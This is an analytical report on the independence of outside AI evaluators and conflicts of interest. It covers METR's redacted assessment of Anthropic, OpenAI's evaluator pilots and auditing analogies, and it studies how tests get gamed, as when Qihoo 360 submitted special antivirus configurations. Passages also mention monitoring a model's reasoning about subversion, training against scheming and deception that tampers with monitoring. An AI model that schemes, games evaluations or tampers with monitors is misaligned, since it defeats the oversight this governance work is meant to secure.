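It isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, wrote that the sale could be the largest ever. Evidence that its models were improving twice as fast might please investors but could alarm governments, although it also supported Amodei's argument that the industry should slow down. So Anthropic letting METR publish the headline estimate is only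 weak evidence that it would accept a finding plainly bad for business.

METR's criticism of Anthropic's own reporting is a better test. METR wrote that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", and its review of that report compared the public wording with the less confident private version. The agreement allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information from the review, including the private wording, but Anthropic let METR publish the embarrassing comparison.

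### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic was less open about the evidence for the acceleration estimate. METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because competitors could use the confidential material to speed up their own AI development.

METR could say this because it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information.

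Redactions can mislead even when each one has a good reason. For example, an evaluator might have ten pieces of evidence, five suggesting a large speedup and five a small one. If the company removes four of the first five because they reveal its methods, readers see one piece for a large speedup and five for a small one. The evaluator can correct that impression by saying which way the missing evidence pointed. METR's case was harder because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to combine it.

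An outside economist or computer scientist might have interpreted the evidence differently, but can't examine it. The published estimates alone would support a speedup of anywhere from slightly above 1 to nearly 3, so anyone who accepts the figure of about 2 is relying partly on METR's judgment of material that only it and Anthropic have seen. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR had access and expertise, but nobody else can repeat the most important part of its analysis. (Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.)

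Anthropic's explanation is plausible. If the redacted pages showed how it had sped up its research, publishing them could help other companies do the same, which a company worried about the pace of AI would want to avoid. The explanation is also convenient, because a company would want to hide such methods from competitors for commercial reasons anyway. Both motives would have led to much the same redactions in this case, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

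METR began this assessment two months before Anthropic announced the October terms, so these redactions don't show how those terms will work. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the result, but under the October terms it would have to fit each redaction into a category defined in advance. Details of model architecture are one such category, but the pace of a company's research, or the number of experiments its staff can run with AI's help, would not obviously count. Much more evidence in METR's next report would show that the new terms had made a difference, but if Anthropic removes a similar share, the categories are probably broader than they sound.

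### Parliament asks for the full report

The redactions soon led to a dispute with the British Parliament. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic asking for the full report and the basis for the redactions.

Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), its head for the UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote. She called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

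Byrne replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. In his letter, Byrne (2026) accepted that a company might have good reason to keep commercially sensitive material from the public, but said it could still show the material to a committee in confidence. He also said that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

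The request for a confidential copy is harder for Anthropic to refuse. Anthropic says it is concerned that competitors would benefit, which could happen only if the committee leaked the report. Anthropic could reasonably think that politicians are more likely to leak it than METR, which handles confidential material from several AI companies and would lose its access if it were careless. But Anthropic would then be arguing that an elected committee is less trustworthy than an evaluator the company chose, even though both sides call the evidence serious.

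Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, a committee of the foundation's board will read the complete findings, so at least someone besides the evaluator and the company's managers will see them. But that committee can't reassure someone who doubts OpenAI's governance as a whole. A parliamentary committee is fully outside the company, but it may lack the technical staff to judge what it reads.

### METR's ties to the companies

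Gyges argued in a September essay that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because METR was not independent, had too few staff and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced its terms, so it doesn't cover METR's protection from a veto.

The evidence about independence comes largely from METR itself. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compared this with the rules for accountants, who generally have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they are auditing. He thought METR would probably have to withdraw under that standard.

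METR's main protection is that donations fund it and it accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could withstand losing Anthropic's goodwill in a way that a small consultancy living on fees could not. METR does accept free use of AI models. At Anthropic it used them mostly to analyse data for the assessment, but Chan and Huamani report that it also uses what companies provide for its research and engineering. An evaluator that came to rely on free models for its other work would have a reason not to offend the company supplying them.

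Bias can arise without a financial incentive. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, even agents paid a flat fee leaned toward the side they represented. Evaluators who share offices, friends and opinions with a company's employees might likewise find that company's explanations more convincing than a stranger would. These ties haven't stopped METR from publishing unwelcome findings, such as its criticism of the August risk report, but a more distant evaluator might have been harsher, or might have disagreed with METR that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

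Those social ties may also be hard to separate from METR's expertise. Few people understand how leading AI models are trained, and many of them have worked at the same companies, studied together or know the same people. An evaluator with no such connections might take months to understand what an Anthropic engineer told it. This is a good reason to accept some familiarity when choosing evaluators, but it doesn't explain why METR needs to share a building with employees of the companies it assesses.

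Gyges's complaint about staffing is somewhat weaker now that METR has six people inside Anthropic, up from the equivalent of two and a half. Six is still a small team to follow all of a large company's training, testing and monitoring. Apollo also has six people at OpenAI, working on a much narrower question.

His complaint about authority still stands. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside large banks, but those supervisors work for regulators with legal powers, and a bank can't remove them. METR can't order Anthropic to delay a model or repair a safeguard, and Anthropic accepted its presence voluntarily. METR's power comes from publicity. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report, people would ask why, and the company would have broken its chief executive's public promise. That prospect might deter Anthropic in ordinary times,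 but it would be a less reliable deterrent if a report threatened a product worth billions of dollars.

Anthropic also chose METR. The Gujarat reform stopped factories from choosing their auditors and added back-checks, whereas nobody repeats METR's interviews or analysis. A developer that can pick its evaluator can favour one whose general outlook it shares, even if it never tries to influence a finding.

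### OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

OpenAI's agreements give outside evaluators less than the "employee level" access Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo calls its access rules "scoped", less than two months after arguing that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's.

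Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible evaluators and given them valuable work. But he concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of company pledges, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. He took this as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from that promise. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

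OpenAI's best reply is that this is a first phase. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, though they haven't settled the details. Starting small lets both sides find practical problems before an evaluator can reach the company's most valuable secrets. Evaluators also give thieves another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one of them, but METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either.

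These are good reasons to begin cautiously, but they don't justify describing limited access as fulfilling a larger promise. Anthropic faced similar risks and still gave METR tools close to those its own risk assessors have. The planned 2027 assessment will be the clearest sign of OpenAI's intentions. If Transluce again has to ask permission for each kind of record, the September pledge will have lapsed in practice.

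A narrower agreement can produce a more useful report, because an evaluator with access to the whole company might spend months deciding where to look. OpenAI is giving Apollo selected training versions of its models, training data, records of how the models' behaviour changed, and computing power to run its own experiments, all to study one well-defined question. But a narrow agreement works as a check only if the evaluator had a real say in choosing the question and readers don't mistake the answer for an assessment of the whole company.

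### Evaluators with something to sell

Some of the evaluators also sell products or services, and Goodfire is in the most awkward position. OpenAI lists it as one of four embedded assessors, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve training. Goodfire will use its own commercial platform for the work and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a customer fix its product is a different job from telling the public whether the product is safe.

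OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it stayed independent. The refusal counts in its favour, since a company that only wanted OpenAI's money could have accepted. But OpenAI may make another offer or become a larger customer, so Goodfire's owners have good reason to stay on friendly terms with it.

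Apollo offers a monitoring product called Watcher and advertises it prominently on the web page announcing its OpenAI pilot. Apollo's tasks include judging whether OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about subversion. If Apollo found that a leading developer's monitoring missed such reasoning, other companies might take more interest in buying Watcher. That gives Apollo a reason to judge harshly. Gray Swan similarly gains when its tests show that AI agents misbehave.

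Apollo has also worked with OpenAI before, including on a study that tested OpenAI's training methods for preventing models from scheming. This gives Apollo a reason to be lenient, because it may want to work with OpenAI again and has some stake in how those methods turn out. The two interests push in opposite directions but may not cancel out. Apollo could be severe about monitoring, where it has something to sell, and gentler about training methods it helped test. Its plan to publish separate reports on training incentives and detection should make such a difference easier to spot.

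Transluce has a smaller interest of the same kind. The nonprofit makes Docent, software for analysing how AI agents behave, and may use some of its own tools at OpenAI. Anthropic's other evaluators include Accenture, a consulting firm that is paid to help businesses adopt AI and so benefits when its clients trust the technology. Among the evaluators working inside the two companies, METR has the clearest financial separation from them, but its social ties have drawn the most criticism.

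## Separation rules and independence standards

A company can keep a second business from influencing its judgment by disclosing it, separating the staff of the two businesses, not selling both products to the same client, or giving up one of the businesses.

| Rule | Incentive it removes | Incentive it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The gain from customers not knowing about the second business | Every other gain from slanting a result |
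| Internal walls between teams | The staff's own reason to protect the other team's sales | The owner's reason to do so through budgets and appointments |
| No selling both products to one client | The fear of losing that client's other business | The gain from selling the second product to everyone else |
| No owning both businesses | The owner's gain from the second product | The wish to exaggerate, which every seller has |

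An AI developer can't give up its safeguards, but it can have an outside party test them. Financial auditing has the best-studied rules for outside checkers.

### What auditors may not sell

Before 2002, many US audit firms earned large consulting fees from the companies they audited. Enron, an energy trader, paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, and in 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

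The Act forbids a firm that audits a listed company to keep that company's books, design its financial computer systems, value its assets or do its actuarial work. The firm also can't run the client's internal audit, fill management roles there, act as its broker or investment adviser, or provide legal or expert services unrelated to the audit. In several of these jobs, the auditor would be checking its own work. The firm may still sell the client tax advice and some other services if the client's audit committee, a group of independent directors, approves them in advance. It may also sell the forbidden services to companies it doesn't audit.

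The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must hand the work to others after five years, but the firm can keep the client indefinitely. Under a cooling-off rule, a firm can't begin another audit of a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance official worked on its audit for the firm within the past year. The European Union went further in 2016 and usually requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years. It also caps an auditor's fees for other permitted services at 70% of its average audit fee.

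Sarbanes-Oxley moved the decision to hire an auditor from managers to the audit committee, but the client still pays the auditor. The change in Gujarat was larger because factories neither chose nor paid their auditors.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to companies they evaluate. Under this rule, Apollo Research probably couldn't sell OpenAI its monitoring product while assessing OpenAI's monitoring.

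### Did the extra fees make audits worse?

Researchers disagree about whether consulting fees did any harm. In 2001, US companies had to start publishing what they paid their auditors for other work, which made it possible to study the question.

*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts. They also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' accounting judgments. Both can be signs that managers adjusted the figures and the auditor let them.

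DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, examined auditors' own decisions about whether to warn that a struggling company may not survive the coming year. Clients hate these warnings, so a compromised auditor should issue fewer. The study found no significant relationship between the warnings and non-audit fees, and suggested that auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputation more than they valued the extra business.

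Both findings could be right. An auditor faces its greatest legal risk when a client is about to fail, so it may be strict about warning that a client may not survive and lenient about everything else. Accruals can be measured at healthy companies too, but they also reflect a company's performance. When Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) adjusted accruals for performance in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, most of the evidence against the fees disappeared.

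In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found no significant link between these corrections and the fees auditors received for designing financial systems or running internal audits, both of which Congress had banned. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax services made fewer corrections. In *A Review of Archival Auditing Research*, DeFond and Zhang (2014) concluded that there was little evidence that non-audit services lower the actual quality of audits, although they can lower investors' trust in them.

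Congress may therefore have banned something that did little measurable harm. But this is weak reassurance about a company that sells both a detector and a humanizer. Consulting fees give an auditor a reason to please its client, but they don't rise when the audit fails, as humanizer sales do when the detector fails. Detector companies also have much less to fear from lawsuits than auditors do, because their misses seldom come to light.

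### Rules for rating agencies

EU rules from 2009, tightened in 2013, bar credit rating agencies from advising the companies they rate. Analysts must stay out of fee negotiations and rotate between clients. An investor who owns 5% of one agency generally can't own 5% of another. US rules also keep analysts out of fee negotiations and bar agencies from rating securities they helped design. If an analyst leaves to work for a company they rated, the agency has to re-examine the analyst's earlier ratings of it. Issuers still pay for most ratings in both the EU and the US.

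The results have been disappointing. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compares corporate bond ratings before and after the 2010 US law increased the agencies' liability and oversight. After the law, ratings were lower, false warnings were more common, and markets reacted less to downgrades. The study covers the whole law, so it can't isolate the effect of the separation rules. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by being pessimistic. A detector company that faced penalties only for missing AI text might similarly protect itself by flagging more honest writers. In 2015, the European Court of Auditors found that EU supervision of the agencies was well established but not yet fully effective.

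### The AEF-1 standard

AI evaluators have begun writing rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of 12 organisations, published its standard AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Transluce founded and chairs the network, and now works under the standard at OpenAI.

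Its most persistent critic is the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces how wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move between all three. People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he found gaps in most of its clauses.

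The checklist includes a question about whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the provider last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman gives three examples. One evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. Someone who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't include this. Someone who co-wrote a Transluce report on GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to that model's system card. These examples don't show that anyone slanted a finding, but readers would want to know about these ties, and adding a time period and a question about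 job offers would take almost no effort.

A cooling-off period would be more burdensome, since few people outside the AI companies have the necessary skills. Cooling-off periods can also protect a developer's secrets, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest writing them into evaluators' contracts for this reason. A rule written to protect secrets might stop evaluators from joining a competitor but still let them take a job at the company they had just assessed.

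**Ownership and control.** AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, organisationally or financially. It doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor, which could gain from a harsh verdict, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the competitor held. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, a year and a half before Goodfire became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

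The AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is stricter. It calls for embedded evaluators not to be owned or governed by any leading AI company, including competitors of the company being evaluated. It also says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with these companies, which amounts to a same-client ban like the one for auditors, but without a regulator to enforce it. A small shareholding would still be allowed if it didn't bring control.

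**Family ties.** AEF-1 specifically addresses shares held by an evaluator's spouse, partner or dependents. Bak-Coleman invents an evaluator who gave his shares in an AI company to his sister, and whose father invested in the company and funds the evaluator through a charity. None of the specific questions in the checklist would reveal either tie. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* similarly bars staff from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse, partner or dependent. Staff must report other potential conflicts, and Transluce then decides what to do about them.

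Friendships are harder to write rules for, because evaluators can sell shares or decline an assignment but can't easily change the views they share with friends. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites a warning that evaluators and AI company staff share so many networks and ideas that the field could become a "monoculture".

Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce's own policy partly addresses this objection. In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves.

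This can matter even if donors make no demands. If the Anthropic employees' wealth were mostly company shares, and the share price and their gifts both halved, Transluce would lose 16% of its revenue. A severe report on Anthropic could therefore hurt Transluce even if every donor admired the report. The published percentages also count only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so they leave out former employees and outside investors, who could hold just as many shares.

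**Future access.** An evaluator that depends on being invited back has a reason to be lenient, and AEF-1 offers no solution. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) proposes that access programmes put their terms and renewal conditions in writing and run for several years. For a joint testing exercise that included Kenya, it found no public record of how long access would last or how participants could renew it. Multi-year access would let an evaluator publish a harsh report in the first year without immediately losing its place, but the incentive to be lenient would return as renewal approached. A single long term with no renewal would avoid that but would replace evaluators just as they had learned the company's systems.

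### How serious are the gaps?

Besides its specific questions, AEF-1 has a general requirement that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, which could cover a job offer or a sister's shares. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks at Anthropic was METR's own disclosures. However, a general duty depends on evaluators recognising their own conflicts, and forensic experts often thought themselves immune to bias, so specific questions are safer.

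Bak-Coleman's broader complaint is harder to fix. The test in METR's conflict policy is whether full disclosure would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman asks readers to apply that test to a hypothetical group that evaluates BP and Shell with money from a charity funded by oil investors. Most people would trust that group's assessments less, and the comparison is fair with regard to appearances. But excluding everyone with past employment or funding connected to AI would leave very few qualified evaluators. Stricter disclosure and wider sources of funding look more practical for now than complete separation.

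### Internal audit

An internal audit department provides the weakest separation, because its staff work for the company they check. It reports directly to the board, so the manager of the team under review can't simply overrule it. Listed companies and financial firms commonly have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how leading AI developers could set one up.

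A chief audit executive would propose a plan for the board to approve. Auditors could examine the models, the surrounding systems such as access controls and monitoring, or how the company makes safety decisions. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models to go out of date fastest, because attackers keep finding new methods. Auditing the company's decision-making would be cheaper, and the findings would stay valid longer. The company could employ all the auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine an internal chief with outside specialists. Using its own staff exposes fewer secrets but makes the auditors' independence more doubtful.

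Internal auditors could be particularly good at catching selective reporting. If a team ran ten tests and published the best, an auditor with access to the company's records could find the other nine. The board would then know, but it might not want to tell customers, since it also benefits from the flattering figure. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone responsible for checking their risk management and reporting to the board, but it doesn't require that person to come from outside the company.

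### A detector and a humanizer under each rule

The invented company from the economic model shows how much each rule might achieve, though each rule has an obvious way around it. The company's detector catches a share r of rewritten text, earns 100r and costs 50r². Its humanizer earns 40(1 − r), so the company stops improving the detector at r = 0.6 instead of r = 1.

| Rule | r if the rule works | A way around it | r after that |
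|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 0.6 | Not needed | 0.6 |
| Internal wall | 1 | Limit the detector team's budget | 0.6 |
| No selling both to the same client | 1 | Sell to students through personal accounts | 0.9 |
| No owning both | 1 | Earn commission on humanizer sales | 0.9 |

**Disclosure** would require the company to tell schools that it also sells a humanizer. This costs almost nothing, but it does not change the company's revenue or costs unless schools react, so r stays at 0.6. The experiments on disclosure suggest that schools might not discount the company's claims enough. A better rule would make the company publish its detector's miss rate on its own humanizer's output beside the rate for other humanizers. The company could still weaken that rule by choosing easy texts or selling the humanizer under another brand.

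**An internal wall** would give each product its own staff, managers and bonuses, and keep each team out of the other's systems. A detector manager paid only for the detector's profit would raise r to 1, which would cut the company's total profit from 58 to 50 and give the owner a reason to interfere. The owner could do so without anyone crossing the wall, by capping the detector's budget at 18, which pays for an r of exactly 0.6 (50 × 0.6² = 18). A serious rule would therefore need to cover budgets and senior appointments, perhaps by having independent directors approve them.

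**A ban on selling both to the same client** works for auditors because the client is easy to identify. Here the school buys the detector and the student buys the humanizer used to evade it. If the law counted only the school as the client, the company could not include a humanizer in the school's licence, as Grammarly for Education does, but students could still buy one separately. A stricter version would also bar sales to students at any school that uses the detector. The humanizer's remaining customers would then face other companies' detectors, and this company would have no reason to make its own less effective.

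The stricter version would be hard to enforce. The company could block school email addresses, but students would sign up with personal ones. If a quarter of the original sales continued this way, the humanizer would bring in 10(1 − r) from them, and the company would stop at an r of 0.9. To prevent more of these sales, it would have to check where its customers study, and so collect more data about honest students too.

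**A ban on owning both** would force the company to sell or close one business. This would remove the owner's direct interest, but contracts could recreate some of it. If the detector company took a 25% commission for sending worried writers to the humanizer, it would again gain 10(1 − r) and choose an r of 0.9. An investor in both companies could also press them to protect their combined profits, so the rule would need limits on shared ownership like those for rating agencies.

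The law would also have to define a humanizer. A definition based on purpose would exclude tools from companies like Grammarly and QuillBot, which say their products aren't meant to fool detectors. One based on effect might cover any writing assistant, because ordinary rewriting can make AI text harder to recognise. Superhuman could delete its humanizer, keep GPTZero, and still offer rewriting that has much of the same effect.

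### Losing what the humanizer team knows

Strict separation could make the detector worse if its engineers depended on the humanizer team for samples and advice. Suppose robustness costs 50r² with that help and more without it. If the cost rose to 83r², an independent detector company would stop at an r of about 0.6, the same as before separation. If it doubled to 100r², the company would stop at 0.5. With these numbers, separation improves the detector only if losing the help raises costs by less than about two-thirds.

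Most detector companies would probably lose less than that, because they can subscribe to humanizers, as Pangram did. But a subscription doesn't provide customer records or early access to a humanizer's next version, which would let a detector team prepare for an attack before it reached schools.

A one-way information barrier would keep most of this benefit. The humanizer team would give the detector team samples and details of new methods, but learn nothing about the detector that an ordinary customer couldn't. The owner would still have a reason to limit the detector's budget to protect humanizer sales, so this arrangement suits a company whose humanizer earns little.

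Another possible drawback of separation is that humanizers could get better at evading detection. A company that owns both products may limit its humanizer to avoid making its detector look unreliable. A new owner without a detector would not have that reason to hold back.

### What the law requires

No US law appears to require companies to separate detection from evasion. *Key Institutional Considerations* lists eight US laws and bills on independent AI evaluation as of October 2026, all of which cover evaluators and auditors of AI systems. The Federal Trade Commission's order against Workado requires evidence for accuracy claims but doesn't restrict what else the company may sell. Competition authorities can block a purchase like Superhuman's acquisition of GPTZero, but they would have to show harm to competition, which is a different problem from a conflict of interest.

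Rules on outside evaluators of AI models are stricter. *Key Institutional Considerations* reports that California's new system for approving evaluators requires them to demonstrate independence, though developers don't have to use an approved evaluator. An Ohio bill would let the state withdraw the licence of an evaluator that lost its independence. Illinois has the strictest law of the states that have passed one. From 2028, its largest AI developers must undergo yearly audits by people who are competent and financially independent of them.

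Even in Illinois, the developer hires the auditor. The law requires each developer to "annually retain a third party" for the audit, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. How much separation this creates will depend on whether an auditor can count as financially independent while the developer pays its fee, and whether it may sell the developer other services. The EU's code of practice is similarly open to interpretation. It calls for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop report on what qualification and independence should involve.

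## Independent testing bodies and who pays for them

Separation rules limit what else a company may sell, whereas independent testing has an outside body test the company's product. The conflict remains if the company can still influence the test. A company that picks its tester can pick a lenient one, and a company that sees the test items beforehand can train its product on them. If it supplies a special version for the test, a good result doesn't apply to the version customers get. A tester that needs the company's money may go easy on it to be hired again, and a tester that needs its permission to publish may never release a bad result.

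Outside testers have evaluated antivirus and face recognition software for years, and their experience shows how companies get around some of these controls and how a tester can enforce others.

### Qihoo 360's two configurations

Antivirus programs contain engines, the components that recognise malicious files. In 2015 the Chinese company Qihoo 360 offered a program with four engines, including its own, QVM, and one from a rival, Bitdefender. Three testing labs found that every copy Qihoo had submitted to them had Bitdefender's engine switched on and QVM switched off. As far as they could tell, the copies available to users in Qihoo's main markets had QVM switched on and Bitdefender's engine switched off.

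The labs' joint statement, *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, said that the settings customers had would give them "a considerably lower level of protection" and probably more false alarms. The labs revoked all the certifications and rankings they had given Qihoo that year. Someone who downloaded the program from Qihoo's website might not have discovered that the test and customer settings differed, because some copies on apparently public pages also had the test settings.

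According to the labs, Qihoo eventually confirmed that the default engine settings differed. But South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reports that Qihoo publicly denied giving testers a different version and withdrew from the three labs' tests. Both statements could be literally true if only the settings differed, but that distinction would not have helped most users, who never change them.

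AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360* page lists results for the company again from August 2015. In October 2017 the lab published two protection scores for the same program, 1 with the default engine and 4 with engines from Avira and Bitdefender. That was a later version, so the scores don't measure the gap between default and non-default engines in 2015. But when a lab publishes both scores, a company gains nothing by submitting its program with non-default engines turned on.

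An online text detector runs on the company's own servers, which makes it easier for the company to use a different cut-off for any account it recognises as a tester's. Comparing the submitted version with one bought through ordinary accounts would expose this.

### NSS Labs and the standards group

Companies can also influence the rules for fair testing. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) has both antivirus vendors and testing labs as members. In September 2018, NSS Labs, a member lab, sued AMTSO and the vendors CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. According to SecurityWeek's *Simmering Tensions in the Antivirus World Erupt Again*, NSS Labs alleged that vendors had agreed to boycott labs that didn't follow AMTSO's testing standard. It also said vendors used licence terms to forbid comparative tests and had easily outvoted the labs when AMTSO adopted the standard.

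AMTSO denied NSS Labs' claims and pointed out that an NSS Labs employee had helped develop the standard. CrowdStrike called NSS Labs a "pay-to-play testing organization" and accused it of obtaining products by fraud.

AMTSO conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified for a legal protection meant for standards bodies that balance competing interests. It noted that requiring 70% of the votes to pass a standard doesn't ensure consensus when one group has overwhelming voting power. If vendors held 80% of the votes, for example, they could pass one that every tester opposed.

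A federal judge dismissed the case in August 2019. According to Schwabe, the law firm that defended AMTSO, the standard was voluntary and having more vendors than testers did not amount to coercion. The judge let NSS Labs amend its complaint, but the company dropped the case that December, so the courts never established whether the vendors had organised a boycott. NSS Labs (2019) said AMTSO had become fairer and more balanced over the previous year.

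Vendors can have good reasons to object to a test. CrowdStrike sued in 2017 to stop NSS Labs from publishing a test of its Falcon product. TechTarget reported that when the companies settled, NSS Labs retracted the results, admitted they were incomplete and apologised. A testing body needs a way to correct its mistakes without letting companies block results they dislike.

NSS Labs closed in October 2020 and blamed the pandemic, but former employees said its financial problems had begun earlier, according to TechTarget's *NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil*. The company did not charge vendors for its group tests and earned money from private tests and from selling reports. Vendors could therefore still reduce its income by not buying either.

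Testers of AI detectors already face similar licence terms. Copyleaks cited such terms when it blocked GPTZero's account. A testing body would need a legal right to buy and test any detector on the market, and a board on which detector companies couldn't outvote everyone else.

### How NIST tests face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software on photographs that the developers never see. *Still Face 1:1 Verification Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2017) sets out the rules for software that checks whether two photographs show the same person. Any organisation worldwide can enter free of charge. Entrants submit compiled software, which NIST can run without seeing the source code, and NIST publishes the results under the developer's name.

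The developer first runs its software on a few validation images and sends in the output. NIST checks that it gets the same output on its own computers, measures the software's speed, runs the full test and posts a report. The software must not contact a server during the test, so it can't send the photographs to its developer or get answers from a better system. If NIST detects an attempt to do so, it stops all tests of that organisation's software and deletes the reports on it. The software must also give the same answer regardless of which images it has already processed, which prevents it from learning during the test.

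A developer could still submit many slightly different versions of its software, keep whatever changes raised its score, and end up with software that fits NIST's photographs unusually well. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) gives this as one reason NIST accepts only one submission every four months.

Large test sets also reduce the effect of chance on scores. For a 2019 report on demographic differences, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images. With 18,000 essays instead of 180, the three-point chance variation in the best-of-ten example would shrink to 0.3 points.

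Developers take part in NIST evaluations partly because many public and private contracts expect or require them, according to Biometric Update. These buyers treat a missing result as a bad sign, and the classic argument about voluntary disclosure depends on buyers doing so. Schools that buy text detectors generally have no comparable result to ask for.

NIST's method doesn't prevent a vendor from doing what Qihoo did, which was to submit software that differed from the product it sold. NIST accepts experimental prototypes, so a buyer would have to check that the tested version matches the one on sale.

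A similar body for text detectors could collect new human essays, generate AI essays, and run some of the AI essays through current humanizers. Humanizers change often, so one test every four months might be too slow. The body could add newly humanized text every month while still limiting how often companies submit detectors.

### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for auditing AI developers. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum. His many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if developers adopted the plan.

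Under the plan, auditors would examine whole companies as well as individual models. An auditor who examined only a company's best-known product might correctly find it well protected and never see a riskier internal version. The plan defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
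|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model; some internal information | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between written policy and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Extensive documents, test logs, computing records and staff interviews | Problems outside the areas sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
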